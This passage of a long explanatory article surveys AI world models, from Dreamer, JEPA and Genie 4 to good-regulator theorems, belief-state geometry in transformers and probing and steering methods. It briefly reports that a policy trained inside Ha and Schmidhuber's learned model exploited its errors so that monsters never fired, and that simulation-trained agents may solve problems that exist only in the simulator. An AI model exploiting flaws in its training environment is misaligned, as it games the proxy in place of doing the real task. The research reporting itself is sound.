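Now suppose the encoder was slightly off, and the true lean was 2.1 degrees. If the cart rolls, the true sequence is 2.1, 2.15, 2.225 and about 2.34 degrees. The choice was still right, but the prediction error has grown from 0.1 to 0.34 degrees. After ten ticks the error would be 0.1 × 1.5¹⁰, or about 5.8 degrees, while the model still predicted a lean of 2 degrees.

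A learned model also makes a new error at every step. If each step adds an error of at most ε, and the system multiplies any existing error by L, then after n steps the total can reach

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

With ε = 0.1 and ten steps, the total error for the pole can reach about 11.3, because L is 1.5. For a box that someone pushes across a floor, L is about 1 and the total is at most about 1. For a marble settling in a bowl, L might be 0.5, and the total never exceeds 0.2. So the harm a model error does depends on the environment.

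One remedy is to plan several steps, carry out only the first, take a new picture and plan again. This stops old errors from building up, but the planner has to run the whole search at every step. The Dreamer systems, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, instead simulate short rollouts during training. They use these to train a policy, a network that maps a state directly to an action, and a second network that estimates the reward still to come after the rollout ends. DreamerV3, which *Nature* published in 2025, handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings and learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples. Dreamer 4, from later that year, collected diamonds after learning only from recorded play and training inside its own model. Across Atari games, continuous control and Minecraft, Chu and colleagues find that training on simulated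 rollouts can match or beat methods that learn without a model.

A policy trained inside a model can also learn to exploit the model's mistakes. In some of Ha and Schmidhuber's runs, the policy found a way of moving that kept the monsters from ever firing in the model, though they still fired in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the model's predictions more random, so that tricks that relied on one exact prediction no longer worked reliably.

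### Leaving out the leaves

Because the decoder has to rebuild the whole picture, training pushes the latent state to carry whatever is in it, including the leaves moving behind a robot. Nobody can predict how each leaf will move. LeCun, quoted by IBM, argues that a generative model that "predicts every detail of the future" will fail because the world is unpredictable. TuttoTech's *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) notes that when a robot reaches for a cup, the gripper's position relative to the cup matters, but changes in the light on the cup's surface don't.

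In 2022 LeCun proposed a design without a decoder, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It encodes both the present observation and the next one, and makes its prediction in the space of encoded states. In its simplest form, with actions, the loss is

L = ‖F(E(oₜ), aₜ) − E(oₜ₊₁)‖²,

where E is the encoder, F is the predictor, and the double bars measure the distance between the predicted and actual states. If the encoder ignores the leaves, errors about leaves cost the predictor nothing.

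But the encoder can take this too far. Suppose that E turns every picture into zero and F always predicts zero. The loss is then exactly zero, the best possible score, and the representation contains no information at all. Researchers call this representational collapse. Early JEPAs avoided it with training tricks, such as computing the target E(oₜ₊₁) with a slowly changing copy of the encoder that the loss can't adjust directly. LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and LeCun introduced in November 2025, adds a second term to the loss:

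L + λ · SIGReg(Z).

Here Z is a collection of encoded states, and λ sets the strength of the second term. The SIGReg penalty is small when the states have the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. If every picture is encoded as zero, the states have no spread and the penalty is large.

A subtler kind of collapse can occur despite SIGReg. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) encountered it in *H-JEPA* when they trained on DROID, a collection of real robot videos in which the room, lighting and objects change from one episode to the next. An encoder can give each room its own place in the cloud and ignore the robot arm. Prediction is then easy because the room stays the same during an episode, and the SIGReg penalty stays small because the rooms are spread out. Models trained this way scored zero at planning. The researchers fixed this by adding a third term to the loss, which requires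 the model to infer the robot's action from two successive states, something it cannot do from the room alone.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, is the best-known JEPA to have controlled real robots. It has 1.2 billion weights and first learned from more than a million hours of video, without any record of actions. Engineers then trained an action-conditioned version on about 62 hours of robot data. Its planner encodes a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted result is close to that encoding. According to TuttoTech, it completed 65 to 80 percent of tasks that involved picking up and placing unfamiliar objects, using robot arms in two laboratories where the engineers had collected no training data. The settings were controlled, but the system had no task-specific training. Planning each action still took about 16 seconds, a long pause for a robot, but a comparable planner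 that generates pixels took about four minutes. *From Generation to Simulation*, a 2026 review, reports both times from the original experiments.

Later systems plan faster. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains one model both to propose actions and to predict their results, so the planner needs to check only plausible proposals. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it raised success from 28.6 to 89.7 percent on tasks involving a lot of contact and from 10.9 to 46.2 percent on long tasks, while planning 32 times faster. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Choromanska, 2026) found that existing JEPAs for driving were either accurate but slow, or fast but too weak to plan with. Its compressed JEPA evaluates 256 possible paths in 0.8 seconds. When goals were 20 metres away, the paths it chose ended 4 metres off on average, about the width of a traffic lane. Choosing from 8,192 paths reduced the error to 2.8 metres.

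### An ant in a maze

A JEPA that predicts well can still plan badly. Bai (2026), in *LeMario*, rebuilt LeWorldModel, a small JEPA, and trained it on the video game Super Mario Bros. It predicted five steps ahead better than strong baselines, and a planner that used it could bring Mario to within a few pixels of a nearby goal. When Bai set the goal farther into the level, the planner couldn't reliably get Mario over the first major obstacle.

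Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work at LeCun's company AMI Labs, built H-JEPA by stacking more JEPAs on top of the same model. Each level has its own encoder and predictor. Level 2 takes every second state from level 1 and combines the actions in between into one larger action. Level 3 does the same with level 2, so each of its steps covers four steps of level 1.

Planning starts at the top level, level 3, which searches for a few large steps that should end near the goal. The first state it predicts becomes the target for level 2. Level 2 plans smaller steps towards that target and sets a target for level 1, which chooses the robot's movements. After the robot has made some of these movements, the camera takes a new picture and planning starts again.

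The hardest test was a maze that a simulated four-legged "ant" had to walk through, guided by camera images. The single-level model reached the goal in 18 percent of attempts. The three-level model succeeded in 73 percent and used less computation for planning. Adding a fourth level lowered the success rate to 63 percent.

Part of the gain came from a better measure of progress. In level 1's latent space, almost every place in the maze was about equally far from the goal until the ant was close to it, so distance gave the search little guidance. At the higher levels, distance from the goal rose smoothly along the corridors. When Zhang and colleagues kept the single-level planner but measured its distances at a higher level, it succeeded at most 31 percent of the time. They also tested a hierarchy that planned in long and short steps but used the same latent space throughout, and it did only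 a little over half as well as H-JEPA. Most of the improvement therefore came from having both intermediate targets and more abstract states.

The extra levels didn't help in every task. The three-level model did poorly at pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were short and left it with only 58 percent of the single-level model's training examples. On the DROID videos, the researchers compared planned arm movements with a human operator's but didn't run the plans on a physical robot. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) observes that a bad target at the top can also mislead every level below it. WARP-JEPA leaves H-JEPA's models unchanged and trains another network to propose plans, which avoids repeating the full search.

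*Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different division of work, in which the upper level proposes only states within a fixed distance of the current one and the lower level finds the actions that lead there. This improved performance by 135 percent over planning with a single level, mostly because errors had less chance to compound.

### Twenty-four pictures a second

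Google DeepMind's Genie models do generate the pixels. The company unveiled Genie 4 on October 27, 2026 and opened it to subscribers three weeks later. A user supplies a text prompt, a picture or both, then moves through the scene with a keyboard and can type further instructions, such as a change in the weather. According to Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, the model produces 24 frames a second at 720p, with matching sound. Each frame contains about 2.8 million colour values, whereas Bai's Mario model had to predict 192 numbers.

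Ordinary videos don't record which buttons anyone pressed, so a system that learns from them has to work out what counts as an action. The first Genie, in 2024, learned a small set of codes, each for a kind of change that helped explain the next frame, and a user could then use the codes as buttons. Genie 3 generated each new frame from the previous ones, using frames from up to a minute earlier, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. It kept no separate 3D model of the place. If a user turns away from a wall and back again, such a system has to generate the wall again so that it matches the earlier frames.

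Small disagreements build up, as they did with the pole. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* warns that visual details and object permanence can drift, especially in long sessions, after several complex edits or when a user moves around. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* adds that objects can change abruptly or disappear. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model that can simulate humans* gives the limit for a consistent scene as two minutes, twice that of Genie 3. Two minutes is 2,880 frames, all of which the model generates apart from any picture the user supplied.

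Reports differ on how long a session can last. Google DeepMind mentions "a few minutes" of continuous interaction. After the November release, Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) reported that the official model page put it at about one minute. For longer sessions, Google's *Genie 4 is now available* recommends the older Genie 3, which now allows three minutes. The figures may refer to different things, since a product can end a session before the picture deteriorates, but none is long enough for a robot to practise cleaning a house.

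Genie 4 also works with Google's Gemini models, which makes it harder to tell what the video model has learned. Gemini 3.8 Flash can watch the generated scene, break a goal into steps and check whether each succeeded, Mynavi News reports. In one demonstration, Gemini 4 Argon wrote a plan for a humanoid robot to play checkers and passed it to Genie 4 as captions while the simulation ran. If the game made sense, the video model might have tracked the pieces itself, or it might have drawn what the captions described.

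Google DeepMind hopes to train robots and other agents in these scenes. TechRadar points out that an agent that practises with the wrong physics may become good at solving problems that exist only in the simulation. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller did this with the monsters that never fired. Testing whether video models get the physics right takes carefully designed experiments, because a model can show a ball rolling convincingly down a hill without representing any law of motion.

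### Worlds with coordinates

The oldest method is to write the state of the world down explicitly. A physics engine, the kind of program behind many video games and robot simulators, stores the position x, velocity v, mass m and shape of every object. At each tick, it adds up the forces F on an object and updates the numbers:

v ← v + (F/m)Δt, then x ← x + vΔt,

where Δt is the length of the tick. It then checks for collisions and pushes overlapping objects apart. The engine doesn't have to learn anything, because the programmers supplied the laws. A car that leaves the picture keeps its coordinates and will be in the right place when the camera turns back. Researchers also use these engines to train and test learned models. A simulator recorded where the ant was in its maze, so Zhang and colleagues knew when it had reached the goal. DROID has no simulator, which is why they had to compare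 paths instead.

Before a physics engine can simulate a scene, someone has to describe it, including properties that no camera shows directly, such as the friction of a carpet or the weight of a closed box. Cloth, liquids and crumbling food are also hard to simulate accurately. A robot trained with the wrong friction may drop a real cup.

Newer methods can build the geometry from pictures. One of them, Gaussian splatting, represents a scene as a huge number of soft coloured blobs, each with a position, size, direction and transparency. Software adjusts the blobs until the scene matches each photograph when viewed from the same angle. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, generates 3D scenes of this kind from text or images, and in 2026 the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy the company for $8.2 billion. Unlike Genie's frames, such a scene stays the same when the viewer walks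 away and returns. But it describes only how a place looks. The blobs that make up a cup don't include its weight or record that it is hollow and can hold water, so an engineer has to add solid shapes and masses before anything can happen to the cup.

In June 2026 Li divided world models into renderers, simulators and planners. Roughly, a renderer shows what a place looks like, a simulator predicts what will happen there, and a planner decides what to do. Under this scheme, a splat scene is a renderer, a physics engine is a simulator and H-JEPA is a planner. Genie 4 renders very well, but how well it simulates is still in question. The labels are useful because success at one job is weak evidence of ability at another. For example, Genie 4 can draw a superb maze without being able to find the way out, which H-JEPA can do without producing any realistic pictures.

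### Finding the state

These systems also differ in how easily people can find out what they represent. A physics engine is the easiest to inspect, since an engineer can print the ball's coordinates. A splat scene also has coordinates, but they belong to blobs, and the basic method doesn't record which blobs make up the cup.

Anyone watching Genie's output can notice when a chair vanishes, but finding out why is much harder. If a parked car leaves the frame and comes back unchanged, something in the system preserved information about it, but a viewer can't tell from the picture whether that information came from the stored frames, the network's internal state or a caption from Gemini.

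Latent models with a decoder, such as Ha and Schmidhuber's, can turn a predicted future back into pictures, which a person can look at before the robot moves. A JEPA has no decoder, but researchers can train one afterwards. Zhang and colleagues did this for the ant, and the pictures from the higher levels showed its location clearly but lost the pose of its legs. They checked this with probes, which could read the ant's position easily at every level but had more difficulty reading the state of its body towards the top. The legs swing back and forth many times while the ant crosses the maze, so their pose is hard to predict over long steps, and training had led the upper levels to drop it. This separation appeared only where the fastest-changing part of the scene changed at least about twice as fast as the slowest, and there was little sign of it in the object-handling tasks.

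A decoder that has seen thousands of ants can mislead, because it may fill in a likely leg position that the latent state doesn't contain. Complicated probes can mislead too, but a theorem by David Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero identifies conditions under which a simple probe is enough. If the world's true variables follow a bell-shaped distribution, and the training data cover them evenly, LeJEPA recovers those variables up to a rotation. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a test on a simulated arm with two joints. When the training pictures covered the possible positions evenly, the recovered angles matched the true ones with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. When the pictures came from an arm pursuing goals, which is how a working robot produces most of its data, R² never rose above 0.5.

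Language models are probably the hardest to inspect. They have no coordinates to print, and their training never labels any set of activations as the state of the world. A model's description of itself can also be wrong, as Claude's was when it explained its own arithmetic. Researchers therefore have to guess which facts a model might represent, such as where Maria's key is, and then look for each one in its activations.

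## Does competent behaviour require an internal model of the world?

Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, meaning that a robot could sense and react from moment to moment without storing an internal copy of its surroundings. If so, a system might behave well without having a world model. Other researchers have tried to prove the opposite, that good enough behaviour guarantees a model. How much their theorems establish depends on how "model" is defined in each.

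In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered regulators such as thermostats, which respond to disturbances to keep some outcome steady. They measured success by the entropy of the outcome, which is lowest when the same thing happens every time. They proved that the simplest of the best possible regulators always responds to the same state of the system in the same way, so its actions are a function of the system's states, h: S → R. If such a thermostat turns on the heating on one cold morning, it does so on every equally cold morning.

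Conant and Ashby called this function a model, but a list of responses doesn't predict anything. It need not distinguish between states either. If the best response is always the same, as with a pump that should never stop, a regulator that ignores the system satisfies the theorem. Conant and Ashby also acknowledged that a regulator that isn't a model could be just as good, though it would be more complicated than necessary. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) thought the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper might be the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point to many artificial-life systems that perform tasks apparently without a model. They show that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator in terms of a model, which is a weaker claim than that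 the regulator contains one.

### The door that sometimes sticks

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model more demandingly, as one that gives the probability that each action leads from one state to another, to within a known error. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that such a model can be worked out from the choices of any agent that is good at enough long tasks.

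The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, written Pₛₛ′(a), never changes. The agent can get from any state to any other through some series of actions, and it always observes its current state. A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of simple goals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

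The agent is a policy π that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action, without any randomness. It counts as competent up to depth n if, for every goal ψ of at most that depth,

Pr(ψ | π, s₀) ≥ (1 − δ) · max Pr(ψ | π′, s₀),

where s₀ is the starting state and the maximum is over all possible policies π′. The number δ limits the agent's regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best policy. If the best policy achieves a goal 60 percent of the time and δ is 0.2, the agent must achieve it at least 48 percent of the time. The agent's design and training make no difference.

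For any such agent with n greater than 1, the theorem states that the policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose a robot works in a building where one door sticks, and a push opens it with probability 0.35. A researcher who wants to find that number can't see the door or the robot's internals, but can set goals and watch what the robot does first. The researcher offers a goal that the robot can achieve in either of two ways:

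- beep, then push the closed door on ten separate occasions, and have it open at most k times;
- flash its lights, then push the closed door on ten separate occasions, and have it open more than k times.

The robot can't affect how often the door opens. All it can do is bet on the likelier result, and its first action reveals the bet. The chances follow from the binomial distribution:

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better first action |
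|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% | flash |
| 1 | 9% | 91% | flash |
| 2 | 26% | 74% | flash |
| 3 | 51% | 49% | beep |
| 4 | 75% | 25% | beep |

The researcher starts with k = 0 and raises it by one each time. A perfect agent switches from flashing to beeping at k = 3, so the researcher divides 3 by the ten tries and estimates the probability as 0.3. Each try adds two parts to the goal (pushing the door and getting the required result) and the opening signal adds one, so the depth is 21. The theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.15 at that depth. With a hundred tries, the maximum error falls to about 0.05. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole transition rule.

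An agent with δ = 0.2 may bet wrongly when the odds are close. At k = 3 it can choose either signal, because 49 percent is more than four-fifths of 51 percent. At k = 2 and k = 4 the wrong bet would succeed less than four-fifths as often as the right one, so the agent switches at 3 or 4, and the estimate is 0.3 or 0.4. Researchers can estimate the probability even from a bad agent if it can handle long enough goals. With δ = 0.9, an agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but at a depth of 1,821 the error for this door still can't exceed 0.05.

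Rare events are easier to miss. Suppose one push in a hundred breaks the handle. In ten tries, the most likely number of breakages is zero, so a perfect agent bets on "at most zero" and the researcher estimates the chance of breakage as zero. The bet doesn't change until there are 69 tries, which requires a goal of depth 139. An agent that is competent only at shorter goals may never have had to learn that the handle can break.

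Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure on an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents had learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. The average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.17 for the least experienced agents with the shortest goals, and 0.03 for the most experienced agents with long goals. The procedure worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. But these agents planned their actions with an explicit model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can extract an existing model. It provides little evidence about whether agents built without one acquire it.

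### A table that passes the test

As Richens and colleagues point out, the theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities, but not that the agent uses them. An enormous lookup table could list the right action for every goal and history. A researcher could extract the door's 0.35 from its entries, although the table doesn't store that number or use it to choose an action. If a world model has to be something a system uses to predict or act, the table doesn't have one. No real network could hold such a table, so a capable network must choose actions using less storage, and a world model is one obvious way to do that. This argument is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof.

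Short-sighted agents don't need a model even in the theorem's sense. If all of an agent's goals concern the very next state, it has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. In an environment where every action has the same effect, every choice is equally good whatever the probabilities are. Richens and colleagues use this case to prove that the choices of a perfect short-sighted agent put no limits on the transition probabilities. Brooks could therefore be right about a robot that only reacts to the present moment. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents that handle long sequences of goals must learn a model.

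They also assume that the environment stays the same. Wu's system with the old map could satisfy the theorem at the old site and still be lost at the new one. Richens and Tom Everitt had earlier shown that agents able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in their environment must have learned a causal model. This takes more knowledge because, when two things always change together, an agent can pursue its goals without knowing which causes the other, until something outside changes only one of them.

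### Wandering until the door turns up

Real agents often choose partly at random, and they rarely see the whole state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to both cases. With a randomised policy, the researcher looks at which signal the robot is more likely to give. This works only if δ is below one half. An agent that tossed a fair coin between beeping and flashing would always do at least half as well as the best policy, and its choices would reveal nothing about the door. For n tries, the new guarantee is

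|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P)L / n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n,

where L is the natural logarithm of 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ). For the sticking door with 20 tries and δ = 0.2, the largest possible error rises from 0.12 to 0.23.

Cifuentes also shows that the agent doesn't need to handle such complex goals. The original goal includes all 176 ways a door can open at most three times in ten. For agents that don't randomise, choices between just two sequences are enough, such as the door opening twice in a row or staying shut five times in a row.

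The researcher can recover the 0.35 even when the true states are hidden from the robot, as long as the goals refer to those states. Suppose every place in the building looks the same to the robot, so it can't tell the door from a wall. The goals have no time limit, so if it moves at random, it will eventually push the door ten times without knowing it. The robot only has to choose the right signal at the start, which depends on the door's probability and some arithmetic. Cifuentes remarks that the goals in the proof "do not rely on moving intelligently around the world", and that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

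The recovery can fail if the goals instead refer to what the robot observes. When all states look alike, the best policies for such goals are the same whatever the transition probabilities are, so no one can recover the probabilities from them. Cifuentes leaves open how much a researcher could recover in less extreme cases.

This makes the original theorem less informative about competence than it first appears. The proof uses only the agent's knowledge of the odds, so an agent could make every bet in it correctly and still lack useful skills, such as finding the door quickly.

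### Which mode is the machine in?

A language model in its first stage of training only predicts and doesn't pursue goals, so a different argument applies to it. That argument comes from computational mechanics, a theory that physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems.

A simple example is a machine that prints the letters A and B and has two hidden modes. In mode 1 it prints A with probability 0.9, and in mode 2 with probability 0.3. After each letter it changes mode with probability 0.2. An observer knows all this but can't see the mode. The best the observer can do is keep a probability for each mode and update both after every letter. Together, these probabilities are called a belief state.

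At the start the modes are equally likely, so the belief state is (0.5, 0.5). The machine prints A. The chance that it was in mode 1 and printed A was 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the chance that it was in mode 2 and printed A was 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Dividing each by their total of 0.6 gives a probability of 0.75 that mode 1 printed the letter and 0.25 that mode 2 did. The machine may then have changed mode, so the probability that it is now in mode 1 is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. The new belief state is (0.65, 0.35), and the chance that the next letter is A has risen from 60 to 69 percent.

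For any number of hidden states, the update is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where η is the old belief state, x is the new letter, and each entry of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of printing x while moving from one given state to another. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the results, so the division makes the new probabilities sum to one.

The best prediction depends on more than the last letter. After AA, the next letter is A with probability 0.73, but after BA the probability is only 0.61, because the earlier B makes mode 2 more likely. In principle every earlier letter affects the prediction a little, and the belief state summarises everything about those letters that helps predict later ones.

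An internal model can also contain more than the next prediction requires. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that repeats a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. After an observer has seen only "01", the next digit must be the random one, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely after "10", because the observer can't tell whether the 1 or the 0 was random. But if the next digit is 0 in both cases, the one after it is certain to be 0 following "010" and 1 following "100". A predictor that treated "01" and "10" as the same because they gave the same odds couldn't reliably predict what follows both. Training on next-token prediction therefore rewards a network for keeping distinctions that don't affect the next token but do affect later ones.

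This argument requires the best possible predictor to separate histories that lead to different futures, but not to represent the machine as it really is. Infinitely many mechanisms can produce the same stream of letters, so the predictor can't identify the real one from the stream alone. Shai and colleagues expect networks to represent beliefs about the smallest mechanism that would generate the data.

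### A fractal in the activations

Shai and colleagues tested this on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and prints one of three letters at each step. Each belief state is a set of three probabilities that sum to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. When they plotted every belief state that a sequence of letters could produce, the points formed a fractal, with the same pattern repeating at smaller and smaller scales.

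The researchers trained a small transformer to predict the letters without showing it the hidden states. They then fitted a linear map, a simple kind of probe, from its 64 activations at the last layer to the correct points in the triangle. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. To check that the map hadn't created the pattern, they fitted it on a fifth of the examples and tested it on the rest, and the fractal remained. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs and fitted the map again, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

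In Mess3, different beliefs also give different predictions for the next letter, so the fractal might reflect only those predictions. Results from a second process rule this out. The process generates two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has only five hidden states, but an observer can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next bit. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-bit predictions. Here the belief states were spread across several layers.

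The theory doesn't require the beliefs to be readable by a linear map. A transformer built by hand predicts the second process perfectly without such a layout, so perfect prediction doesn't require the tidy geometry, though training tends to produce it. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the networks used the beliefs, or find the circuit that updates them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes that the attention mechanism builds the geometry by moving information within the triangle.

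More training improves the match to the exact beliefs only up to a point. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 small transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had. The fractal became clearer as the predictions improved. In one network trained for ten times longer still, the match eventually got slightly worse and began to level off. A transformer of limited size can't calculate the exact beliefs, so it may learn an approximation instead.

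Large language models form similar representations of processes that are new to them and appear only in a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, most of them newly invented. A linear probe could read the belief state from the activations, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and process. The researchers then replaced the belief state at the last ten positions with a different one. The models' predictions shifted to fit the new belief state, while inserting a random one had no such effect.

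This is stronger evidence than the earlier work had that the models use these beliefs, but it is incomplete. Changing a belief usually also changes the next-letter odds that follow from it, and Balcells and colleagues couldn't establish whether the rest of the belief influences later predictions. The models also weren't ideal observers. For a typical process, one of the best models was about as accurate as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters.

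Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody knows its hidden states. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, therefore added a known hidden state to text written by a language model. As the model wrote, Jerpelea steered its activations along one of eight directions, and the active direction changed in order around a ring. A small transformer trained on the text partly tracked the active direction, and a probe recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. But a control network scored 0.41 after training on text in which the active direction could jump to any of the others. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the current direction by its effect on the words, and only a small part from knowing which direction could follow which. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the language model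 Gemma-2-9B for belief-like shapes without planting a hidden state. Of 13 promising groups of features, only a few carried predictive information beyond that of their individual features, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

For natural language, and even for board games, a full set of beliefs would need far more dimensions than a network has activations at any one position in its input, so a network could hold only a compressed version. Games like chess and Othello are simpler in one respect, because the list of moves determines where the pieces are and an ideal observer always knows the board position. A perfect predictor of legal moves would have to distinguish any two board positions that could lead to different legal moves later. The argument doesn't apply to an imperfect predictor, which may lack much of that structure and still be right most of the time.

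## How can researchers tell what a network represents?

Some methods for finding out what a network represents support stronger claims than others. Probes show only that the activations contain a fact, but researchers can show that the network uses the fact by changing those activations. Feature dictionaries and attribution graphs can trace how one represented fact leads to another, and in a few small networks researchers have worked out the whole calculation.

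### A probe that memorises

The usual probe is linear:

p = softmax(Ah + b),

where h is the list of activations at one word, A is a table of weights with a row for each possible answer, and b is a list of constants. Ah + b gives every answer a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total, so scores of 3 for "drawer" and 0 for "shelf" become about 0.95 and 0.05. Training adjusts only A and b. The network's own weights stay fixed.

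A probe can score well by learning the task from its own training data, even when the network doesn't encode the answer. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network encodes which objects would fit in a drawer. The researcher's texts mention 500 objects, many times each, and a probe trained on some of these mentions gives the right answer for 95 percent of the rest. The researcher then tosses a coin for each object and uses the results as labels. A second probe of the same design, trained on these labels, gets 90 percent of the remaining mentions right. The network can't have encoded the coin tosses, which happened after its training. The probe must have learned to identify each word from the network's activations and memorised its label. The first probe could have done the same with the real labels, so its 95 percent score is weak evidence that the network encodes size.

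A better test would be to train the probe on 400 of the objects and test it on the other 100. Memorised labels would not help with the new objects, so the coin-toss probe's score would fall to about 50 percent. If the original probe still scored 95 percent, the network would have to encode something about size.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced this use of random labels. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity, which is 5 points in the example. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 percent on the real labels and 92.8 percent on random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 percent, a selectivity of 26 points. Shrinking the first probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to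 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

Control tasks assume that random labels measure only the probe's power to memorise. If so, a probe should learn them equally well from any activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions that assumption, because random labels are easier to learn from activations that make it obvious which word they came from. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring instead how compactly someone could transmit the labels with the help of the activations. A complicated probe takes more bits to transmit, so memorising the labels doesn't improve its score. Control tasks remain common, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reads low selectivity as leaving open whether the fact is present.

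Even a perfectly selective probe can't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. A listener can roughly estimate a car's speed from the noise of its engine, but muffling the noise wouldn't change the speed. To find out whether a network uses a fact, researchers have to change the activations that encode it.

### "I am the Golden Gate Bridge"

Researchers can test what a network represents with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the network into another. Suppose Maria puts the key in the drawer in one text and in a box in another, and both texts end with "The key is in the". A researcher runs the network on the box text and saves the activations at one layer and one word. The researcher then runs it on the drawer text, replaces the activations at the same place with the saved ones, and runs the later layers. If the network now predicts "box",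 the copied activations carried something that later layers use to choose the answer.

The choice of texts limits what the experiment can show. If each text mentions only the drawer or only the box, the network might be tracking the key, or it might only be copying the noun that followed "in the". A better pair would mention both the drawer and the box in each text and differ only in where the key ends up.

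Steering needs no second text at the time of the test. The researcher adds a direction v to the activations,

h → h + αv,

where α sets the strength. The direction might be the average difference between activations for two kinds of text, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into features. The most famous example comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who studied Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's current models.

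Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in a Claude model that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Before using it to steer the model, they checked what activated it by asking another Claude model to rate about 1,000 pieces of text on which the feature was active, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clear match. The ratings were consistently high where the feature was strongly active. The feature also responded to descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Greek and Russian, and to pictures of it, although the sparse autoencoder used to find it had been trained only on text.

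Then they held the feature at ten times its highest natural value while the model answered questions. Claude normally replied that it had no physical form when someone asked about it. With the feature turned up, Anthropic reported, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". It also mentioned the bridge in answer to almost any other question.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a little less specific than its name suggests. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objected that the feature is mostly active on text unrelated to the bridge. It also activated weakly for other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the strongest activations affect the output most, and that these were specific to the bridge.

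Another feature from the same model provides better evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour, because steering it had precise effects in both directions. The feature responded to mistakes in computer code, such as a misspelled variable name or a division by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that when the researchers turned the feature up while Claude read a correct program, Claude predicted an error message. When they pushed it far below zero for a program with a mistake, Claude predicted the output the program would have produced without the mistake.

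### Off the ring

The network never reaches ten times the natural maximum on its own, so its response at that level might reveal little about how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that much gentler interventions have the same problem.

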